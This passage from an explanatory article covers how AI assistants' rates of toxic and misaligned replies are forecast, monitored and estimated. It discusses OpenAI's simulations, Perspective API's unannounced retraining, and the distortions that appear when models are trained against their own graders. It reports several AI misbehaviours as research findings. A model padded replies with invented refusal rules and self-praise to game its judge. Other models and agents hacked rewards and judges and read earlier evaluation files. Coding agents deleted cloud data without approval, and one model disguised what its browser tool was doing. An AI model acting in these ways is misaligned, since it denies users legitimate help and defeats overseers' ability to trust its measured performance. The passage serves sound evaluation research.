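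The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published GPT-5.4 results use the second set, which the team made after the release but could not have fitted to the outcomes.

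### How close the forecasts came

Harassment and hate are the two categories closest to toxicity. The table compares the forecast rates per 100,000 replies with the rates the same graders later found in real traffic.

| Release | Harassment, forecast | Harassment, actual | Hate, forecast | Hate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
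| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

All six forecasts were within a factor of two, which is useful for rates this low. The harassment forecasts were all too low, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, which suggests a persistent bias in the simulation rather than chance.

Across all categories and releases, OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, that means a forecast of 0.33% or 0.75%. The worst errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

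The reported correlation between forecast and actual rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both forecasts.

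Repeating the old rate was one of the two baselines that the team had registered for comparison. To score each forecast, they used the log loss on the observed counts. If the forecast rate is *p* and the graders flag *K* of *N* replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. The simulation beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common categories dominate that average, and one large miss, on fabricated facts, accounts for more than the whole deficit. On the eleven content categories, the two methods were almost level.

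The old rate is a strong baseline forecast because many rates changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But using it means predicting no change, so it can't reveal a new problem. The simulation came closer than the old rate to the actual new rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. A deployer can reasonably use the old rate as the default forecast and the simulation to check for large changes.

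The other baseline was OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To turn its failure rates into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line to the results for only three earlier releases. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 content categories, though not for harassment, where it forecast 36.5 and the challenging prompts implied 47.6. The difference in average score was just significant (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in this baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. The advantage was not significant with the original forecasts from before the release (*p* = 0.13).

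Challenging prompts were also worse than the simulation at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on any challenging prompt, so these prompts could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

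### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one or because users' conversations change. After the release, the researchers could separate these causes by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. Since the conversations are the same, any gap between this simulated rate and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulated setting. Any gap between this simulated rate and the forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, must come from the change in conversations.

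The simulated setting caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search or a file may give a different result a month later. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code and a record of earlier responses, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

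Changing conversations had a small effect, but this was measured across successive versions of the same chatbot. A new feature or a viral challenge could change the mix of conversations far more. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week within one release, and in the typical category they varied more than they differed between one release and the next. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Still, the researchers conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

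According to OpenAI, the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Chance also affects forecasts of rates well above that level. The extremism forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, or around two flagged replies in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so a deployer needs the methods for very rare events in such cases.

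The search for new kinds of misbehaviour needs more than one example of each, and the team assumed that its automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003% would appear 20 times on average, so they calculated that it would almost certainly appear at least ten times. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release, but that is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

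### Comparing two simulations

Since the simulation has persistent biases, a forecaster can simulate the old model as well and look at the change. Suppose the simulation multiplies the true rate of a given behaviour by some factor *b*. Then

$$\frac{\text{simulated rate, new model}}{\text{simulated rate, old model}} = \frac{b_{\text{new}}\,T_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}}\,T_{\text{old}}},$$

and if *b* is the same for both models, it cancels. The forecaster can then multiply the old model's real rate, which is already known, by this ratio.

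Scaling the harassment forecasts to correct for simulation error brings all three closer to the actual rates. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. The same correction raises the GPT-5.2 forecast from 29.2 to 60.1 (actual rate 56.0) and the GPT-5.1 forecast from 38.6 to 44.9 (actual rate 70.4). For hate, the correction improves the GPT-5.4 forecast but makes almost no difference for the two earlier releases, whose errors had other causes.

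Several errors do not cancel. Both simulations use the old prompts, so they miss any change in what users ask. If the judge makes more mistakes on the new model's style than on the old one's, or the simulated tools suit one model better, *b* differs between the two models. False alarms also add to the rate instead of multiplying it. An estimator that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies adds about one percentage point to both simulated rates. Subtracting one rate from the other removes this error, but taking their ratio does not.

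OpenAI used this comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on past GPT-5.5 conversations and forecast that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. Two forecast changes were statistically significant: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false positive in each category and did not adjust for testing several, so across ten categories it would produce up to one false positive on average.

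The predicted rise in sexual content deserves particular caution because, in the earlier study, the simulation predicted the wrong direction for this category in all three releases. OpenAI has since improved the simulation, so the new forecast may be better, but the results on the challenging prompts do not support it. On those prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed sexual content 94.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 94.4%. Both results can be right, since they concern different prompts, and only a count of real traffic could show which one described the release.

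The card also estimates the quality of the simulation. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Both sets of rates come from the same model on its own users' conversations, so these figures don't reflect any change in the prompts after release and are not forecast errors.

Comparing two models' rates requires simulating both with the same pipeline, as OpenAI's harassment forecasts show. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together, it found no significant change in harassment, even though its published forecasts had fallen by 85%, from about 56 to 8.6 per 100,000 turns. It had changed the pipeline substantially between the two system cards. Both forecasts also exclude the models' outer safeguards, so users should see fewer violations than forecast.

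The altered pipeline also prevented a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts, and OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future cards. The model-safety chapter of its GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, has no check of the GPT-5.6 content forecasts and no new forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, have no section on such forecasts in their model-safety chapters.

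There is more evidence for coding agents used inside OpenAI. The company forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. It then monitored employees' real use and found an increase of similar size. In a later simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI counted 73 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by Astra, a 53% reduction. Because these counts are small, the real reduction could plausibly be between 30% and 69%. OpenAI warns that these results are weak evidence about outside users, whose tasks are different.

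### Monitoring after release

After release, the deployer can measure the new version's rate directly from a random sample of real replies. To check the forecast fairly, they should use the same definition, unit and estimator as before, and choose the period in advance. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed a window from 7 to 21 days after release. This excludes the first week, when curious users may send unusual prompts. A deployer who worries about those prompts should measure that week separately.

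A single check is not enough, because users and standing instructions keep changing. Suppose the imaginary assistant's raters label 2,000 random replies every week. At the true rate of 0.5%, they will find 10 toxic replies on average. If the deployer investigates whenever they find 18 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one week in 70. If the toxicity rate doubles, there is a 70% chance of an investigation in the first week and a 91% chance within two. If it rises by only half, to 0.75%, the chance is 25% in any given week.

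An automatic estimator can react faster because it can label far more replies. With 100,000 replies a week, the earlier estimator (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) would normally flag 1.45%, and chance would rarely move that by more than 0.1 points. A doubling of toxicity would stand out at once. So would a change in the estimator's own errors, and the two look almost identical until people read some of the flagged replies:

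| What changed | True toxicity rate | Flag rate | Share of flags that raters confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50% | 1.45% | 31% |
| Toxicity doubles | 1.00% | 1.89% | 48% |
| Specificity falls to 98.5% | 0.50% | 1.94% | 23% |

Labelling 500 random flagged replies gives the confirmed share a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the second row from the third. It is therefore sensible to use the estimator to detect a possible problem and human raters to find out what it means. The raters also need to keep labelling some unflagged replies, since a new kind of toxicity that the estimator misses would not change the flag rate.

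If toxicity really has risen, the deployer has to find out whether the system or its users changed. The deployer can save a random set of prompts from before the rise and have the current system answer them again. In the example at the start, where provocative prompts went from 8% to 16%, the toxicity rate would still be 0.49% on the saved prompts but 0.88% on live traffic, so the deployer would know that the change in users' prompts caused the rise. If the rate on the saved prompts had risen too, the cause would be in the system, perhaps a new standing instruction or a broken filter.

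Companies also monitor traffic for a different purpose, to stop harm as it happens. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool-using traffic for misaligned behaviour with a system that can pause some conversations. The system does not cover one of the company's APIs, and on another it receives certain requests without the rest of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may miss cases. A count of its alerts is useful to a security team, but estimating a rate would also require a random sample to show how much the system misses and how often it is wrong.

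Privacy limits every measurement of real traffic. OpenAI's study used only conversations from users who let the company improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, as well as conversations with attached files, which were left out for technical reasons. Williams and colleagues therefore say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

Conversations that the deployer can't sample may well have a different toxicity rate, since someone who wants to provoke an assistant has a reason to choose a temporary chat. Suppose the deployer can sample 80% of the assistant's replies, and 0.4% of those are toxic. If the rate in the other 20% is 0.9%, the overall rate is 0.5%, but even a perfect estimator with an unlimited sample would give 0.4%. The deployer can't correct for this without some information about the excluded conversations, but it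 can at least publish the share of traffic that the sample covers and state that the rate applies only to that share.

Automatically removing personal details before labelling protects users but could affect the labels. An insult aimed at a named person may be harder to recognise once the name is gone. A deployer could check this by having authorised raters label a small sample before and after the details are removed.

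### What outsiders can measure

Researchers, journalists and regulators usually have neither the company's traffic nor the model's token probabilities. They can still send prompts to the model and label its replies, so their main problem is finding realistic prompts.

Williams and colleagues tested one solution, replaying public conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of real chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users let researchers publish their anonymised conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply in a random 100,000 of these conversations, and graded the new replies for the same 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the estimated rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

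Simulations that used WildChat prompts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations that used recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is a good result for prompts that were up to three years old and written for much weaker models. An outsider could use this method to tell whether a behaviour occurs in about 1 in 1,000 replies or 1 in 100,000, but not to rank two similar models with confidence.

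Part of that weakness comes from sample size. If the rate of harassment is 8.6 per 100,000, 100,000 replies will contain about 9 cases on average, but chance could produce anywhere from 3 to 15. Two models with the same true rate could easily appear to differ by a factor of two.

Companies rarely publish a model's private reasoning, so the researchers also tested hiding it from the grader. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The missing reasoning is not a problem for an outsider who measures toxicity, because the graders for disallowed content do not need it.

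The method may be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT and may represent ChatGPT's users better than theirs. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to run the same comparison on their own traffic. Outsiders may also test a model through an API, without the consumer product's system prompt and filters, in which case they measure a rate for the model rather than for the product.

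An outsider who does not know the mix of prompts can publish a separate rate for each kind. For the model at the start of this section, these would be 5% for provocative prompts and 0.1% for the rest. If provocative prompts make up between 5% and 20% of the total, the overall rate is between 0.35% and 1.08%. This wide range shows readers how much of the uncertainty comes from the missing traffic data, and the company could narrow it by publishing the share of prompts that are provocative.

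When an assistant posts its replies in public, outsiders can count real outputs instead of simulating them. Suppose the imaginary assistant also answers questions on a social network, where it posts 600,000 replies a month. A research group samples 10,000 of one month's replies at random, and its raters find that 80 are toxic. The estimated rate is 0.8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.64% to 0.99%, or 3,800 to 6,000 toxic replies that month.

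This interval covers only random sampling error. The estimated number of toxic replies also depends on the total of 600,000, and if that total is 20% too high, the estimate is too. Deleted posts could cause a larger error. If the network removed half of the toxic replies before the group collected its sample, the assistant's rate when posting was about 1.6%, twice the estimate. The group could detect much of this loss by collecting posts as soon as they appear and checking later which ones have disappeared.

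The sample must also be random. If the group searches for insults or gathers examples from users' complaints, it may find hundreds of toxic replies, but it can't calculate a rate without knowing how many harmless ones it passed over. Even a perfect count of public replies does not describe private conversations, where people may ask for different things. In this example, a company and its critics could disagree because one cites the public rate of 0.8% and the other the overall rate of 0.5%, though both figures would be correct.

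## Keeping the estimator stable and independent of the model it measures

A deployer who compares this month's toxicity rate with last month's assumes that the estimator hasn't changed and that nobody has used it in the meantime to train or filter the assistant. If the estimator changed, the two rates are on different scales. If developers optimised the assistant against the estimator, the assistant may have learned to exploit its errors. Perspective API, which became the standard classifier for toxicity research, had both problems.

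### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. It scores the toxicity of a short text between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists scores for related attributes, such as insults and threats. The service is free and fast and covers 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

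Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used the Perspective API to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 tested it or compared other classifiers with it, and 18 were critiques. Once *RealToxicityPrompts* and other benchmarks relied on it, researchers had to use it too if they wanted comparable results. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this habit, more than any evidence of accuracy, made it the standard.

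Jigsaw normalised the scores on data with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. The scores therefore overstate the chance that a text is toxic wherever toxicity is rarer, as in the imaginary assistant's replies. Researchers still turned the scores into labels with thresholds such as 0.5 or 0.7, often without reporting the threshold. The classifier also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. A 500-token reply has about 375 words, so the classifier would have missed an insult in roughly the last three quarters of it.

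In Jigsaw's own early tests, the classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such biases to the training data, where raters had labelled most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender as toxic. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it. Other researchers found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages, and that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could not explain these differences because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or what texts they saw.

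Jigsaw will shut down the Perspective API on 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score a new text or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive preserves a baseline for those texts, but it can't be used to score a new model's output.

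### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained the classifier several times, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users could not choose an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The published scores dated from before September 2020. The paper reports that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

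Many of these changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several obscene prompts that the old version had missed rose above 0.5. But a comparison that mixes scores from the old and new versions is unreliable, even if the new classifier is better.

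Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) only about six months after its release. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of the 37 models, but 24 changed rank because a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved. Ranks lower down were less stable because the models there were nearly tied, with only 1.1 percentage points between 23rd and 34th place after rescoring.

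Papers on reducing toxicity are more exposed to changes in the scorer because they often copy older methods' scores from earlier publications. The method UDDIA had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, they got 0.236. If a rival method had produced identical texts and been scored with the newer version, it would have appeared to reduce toxicity by 29% relative to UDDIA's published score.

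### Changed scores between system cards

OpenAI's system cards raise a similar problem with the company's own graders. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, the model scored 0.868 for hate on challenging prompts, where 1 means no reply broke the policy. OpenAI traced the low score to translation requests that its policy allows. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 for hate. By then OpenAI had also merged its hate and harassment tests.

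The merger would normally lower the older models' scores, since they had done worse on harassment than on hate. GPT-5.4, for example, had scored 0.943 on hate and 0.790 on harassment. But GPT-5.4's score is still 0.943 in the July card, and the hate scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also match those in April. These three models' scores are the same in all eight categories that the two cards share, while GPT-5.5's changed in seven. OpenAI may have carried the old scores over, or the merged test may consist mainly of the old hate prompts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rise from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 comes from a better model, a newer snapshot of GPT-5.5 or a corrected grader.

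OpenAI does warn that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores outside the July table are generally not comparable with those in it. It handled a similar change better in the GPT-5.5 card, where it recomputed the previous models' scores after updating its implementation of HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

### Filtering and training with the estimator

A fixed estimator can still become misleading if developers use it to improve the model. For example, they may remove training texts it flags, reward the model for unflagged replies, or have the model write several replies and show the user one that passes.

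The effect of filtering replies is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the earlier estimator, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, checks every reply, and the assistant rewrites each flagged reply until it passes. Of 100,000 first attempts, 98,555 pass, and 50 of those are toxic. The true toxicity rate therefore falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%, but the estimator now gives a rate of zero because every reply has already passed it. The Rogan-Gladen correction would turn this into −1.1%, since it still assumes the old error rates, while the estimator now misses every remaining toxic reply.

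Training has a less predictable effect, because a model can avoid flags by being less toxic, by writing toxic text that the estimator misses, or by avoiding harmless text that it wrongly flags. Suppose training removes 90% of flagged replies, toxic and harmless alike, and the flag rate falls from 1.445% to 0.14%. Since most flags were false alarms, training has removed more than two harmless replies for every toxic one. If toxic replies also become subtler, and the unflagged ones rise from 0.05% to 0.15% of all replies, the true rate falls from 0.5% to 0.195%, a drop of 61% compared with the 90% drop in the measured rate.

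Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity throughout the research that used Perspective API. In some cases it scored both the texts used to train a model and the model's output. Surana and colleagues' study of GPT-2's toxicity includes a milder recent example. They also tested DExperts, which steers GPT-2 with two helper models, one fine-tuned on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. The comments came from a Jigsaw dataset, and Perspective API scored the results. Every steered continuation scored below 0.5, compared with about 95.8% of the ordinary ones. On prompts designed to draw out implied hate, 98.5% of steered continuations did. Perspective API often misses implied hate, so the true share of harmless continuations may be lower.

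### What human raters found

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. They tried three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They removed training documents that scored above a Perspective API threshold, steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote, or generated up to four continuations and kept one with a low toxicity score. They trained a separate classifier for the last method so that the same tool would not both filter and grade the output.

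In the automatic evaluation, the original model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44% of non-toxic prompts. The strictest training-data filter, which removed 78% of the documents, reduced this to 17%, and adding output filtering reduced it to 1%.

Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen. At least three people rated each of about 300 continuations from each version of the model, and the average human score fell along with the automatic one. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 were harmless. The rank correlation between human and automatic scores fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter and 0.17 with output filtering added, though it returned to 0.49 with steering added as well. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's flagged continuations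 and 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's.

False positives make up a larger share of flags partly because toxic outputs become rarer. If the imaginary assistant's toxicity rate fell from 0.5% to 0.05% and the estimator's error rates stayed the same, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 31% to 4%, even if the model had learned nothing about the estimator's weaknesses. Whether or not it had, further reductions in the flag rate would be poor evidence of less toxicity.

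The classifier's bias also affected comparisons between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective API gave a toxicity probability of 22% for African-American English prompts and 14% for White-aligned English prompts. Human raters found no clear difference, although they rated only 100 continuations per dialect.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured what a language model loses when it is detoxified. They applied four methods to GPT-2, including steering and output filtering, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, for three of them. With steering, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also compared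 continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original, using 50 prompts in White-aligned English and 50 in African-American English. They rated the detoxified models' continuations less toxic under every method, but usually less fluent and less relevant, especially for prompts in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the methods steer the model away from both the dialect and any mention of minorities. Part of the general loss probably comes from training on website comments and testing on tweets. A toxicity rate does not measure this damage. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Avoiding a subject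 in this way can only lower the number of outputs flagged as toxic.

### Optimising against judge and reward models

Reinforcement learning can put much more pressure on an estimator. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues introduced the usual way to study this, training a model against one reward model and scoring it with another that played no part in the training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two scores shows how far the model exploits quirks of the first reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this gap grows predictably with more training. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the growth, but helps less each time.

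Mathematics allows a cleaner test than toxicity, because researchers know the right answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school problems, using rewards from a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The judge rejected about 74% of wrong answers before training but only 14% late in training. If wrong answers stand for toxic replies, these rates are the judge's sensitivity, so a correction based on the original error rates would fail badly.

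Better judges were harder to exploit. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%, while with a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Wang also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, which raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so the judge was not the only reason it failed to improve.

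A second automatic estimator may not reveal the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then used the smaller judges to train other models. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most models eventually got the maximum score from them, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Using larger judges only delayed this.

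With judges that reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores rose too, but one model got its high scores by refusing requests, inventing a policy that banned them and adding a note praising its own refusal. When a user asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that it could not write text of any kind. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's output to a baseline's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. Liu and colleagues discovered the strategy by reading the output, and found it in all 100 examples they inspected. Human raters would see at once that such replies are useless but would still label them non-toxic, so a deployer needs to measure helpfulness alongside toxicity.

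The judges' agreement with the reference on a fixed test set did not predict what happened when models were trained with them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with the reference slightly more (an alpha of 0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (0.86). Yet models trained with the larger judge ended up with low scores from the reference, while those trained with the smaller one produced the high-scoring refusals. Likewise, an estimator's agreement with human labels on existing replies is weak evidence of how it will perform after a model has trained against it.

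A system can be optimised against its evaluator without changing the model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote another system's prompt to raise that system's score from a judge. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program made every answer begin with an introduction full of them. A deployer who keeps editing an assistant's standing instructions until fewer replies are flagged risks the same result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that in some early runs, the agents under test could read files with earlier evaluation results. On 47 contract-analysis cases, the pass rate was 100% with this exploit, compared with 68.1% under clean conditions.

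People can also tune the judge too closely to the examples they test it on. Wahi's judge agreed with 80% of the reference labels on the 15 examples used to adjust its prompt, but with only 51.9% on the full set of 54. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that a model labelled the other 39 examples, so mistakes in those labels may explain part of the drop.

### Separate estimators for training and measurement

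Developers still have good reasons to use estimators in training. Welbl and colleagues' human raters found that toxicity did fall, and the output filter in the calculation above removed nine tenths of the toxic replies. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025), training with a safety reward reduced toxicity according to two guard models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge. Keeping an accurate estimator out of training just to preserve it for measurement would expose users to more abuse.

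The benefit is hard to measure. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* describes a small experiment in which a text classifier chose the better and worse replies for preference training. The share of toxic replies to 100 hostile prompts fell from 23% to 11%. When classifiers that read the model's activations chose the replies instead, it fell to 14% or 15%. But the same text classifier graded every result, which favored the model it had helped train. With one run per method and 100 prompts, human raters could easily have ranked the methods differently.

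The simplest remedy is to use one estimator to filter data, reward the model and select replies, and a different one only to measure. The two should have different training data and preferably different developers, because classifiers trained on the same comments are likely to make the same mistakes. As with any new version, the deployer also needs fresh human labels for a random sample of the model's replies.

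Even human labels give a biased toxicity rate if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose developers make 20 versions of the assistant, all with a true toxicity rate of 0.5%, and raters label 2,000 replies from each. On average, the raters will find ten toxic replies per version, but only about 4.6 in the version with the fewest. That version will appear to have a rate of about 0.23%, even though nobody trained the model on the labels. The deployer should therefore measure the chosen version again on new replies.

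### Open-weight classifiers and hosted services

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a successor to Perspective API from its history. The five technical requirements are reproducible results, a clearly stated scope of validity, the use of context, scores that reflect disagreement among people, and separate tests for each language. The other five concern governance: independence from vendors and from the systems under test, openness to outside inspection, a definition agreed with affected communities, regular independent audits, and funding from several institutions.

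They compare the existing tools mainly on reproducibility and validity.

| Tool | Can users fix the version? | Who defines toxicity? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | No, the model behind its single name may change | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories |
| Detoxify | Yes, it is open | Jigsaw, through the training data; swearing counts as toxic whatever its intent |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes for the weights, but users must also fix the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt |

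Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both requirements. They were judging tools that a whole research field could share, and they did not test them. A single deployer can come closer to meeting them by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, fixing its prompt and testing it against human labels for one definition of toxicity. The resulting rate would be comparable with another company's only if both used the same model, prompt and definition.

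A hosted service requires no hardware from the deployer, and the provider can update it when new slang appears, whereas a fixed copy slowly goes out of date. A hosted service is reasonable for filtering replies, where an unannounced improvement does little harm. An open-weight model is better for measuring a rate over several years, because the deployer can run the same version again and decide when to replace it.

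### A working procedure

For the imaginary assistant, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the estimator and record everything that affects its labels: the version of the model, the full prompt, the settings, the threshold and the date. Save the replies and their raw scores as well as the labels, so that others can apply a different threshold later.
2. Keep a frozen set of replies and rescore it before every measurement. It could contain 10,000 harmless replies and a few hundred toxic ones, all with human labels. Nobody should use it for training.
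3. Before replacing the estimator, run the old and new versions on the same replies for at least one reporting period.
4. Publish the policy text, the threshold and the estimator's version with the toxicity rate, along with its measured sensitivity and specificity.

For benchmarks such as HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen set of texts and rescoring every model if the results on that set change. Because the texts stay the same, sampling error does not affect the comparison. If flags among the 10,000 harmless replies rise from 100 to 150, specificity on them has fallen from 99% to 98.5%, and the deployer can find the cause before reporting a false rise in toxicity. The set can't show how well the estimator handles new slang or a new model's style, so the deployer still needs fresh human labels. The deployer also needs permission to store users' conversations for this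 purpose.

Running the old and new estimators side by side prevents a false trend. Suppose the new estimator has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 99.8%. On 100,000 replies with 500 toxic ones, it flags 659, while the old one flags 1,445. A deployer who switched without running both would report that toxicity had fallen by more than half. With both sets of labels, the deployer can see that the estimator caused the whole change. Raters can concentrate on the replies where the two disagree, since only those contribute to the difference. If the deployer has kept the earlier replies, it can also relabel them with the new estimator and republish the series on a single scale.
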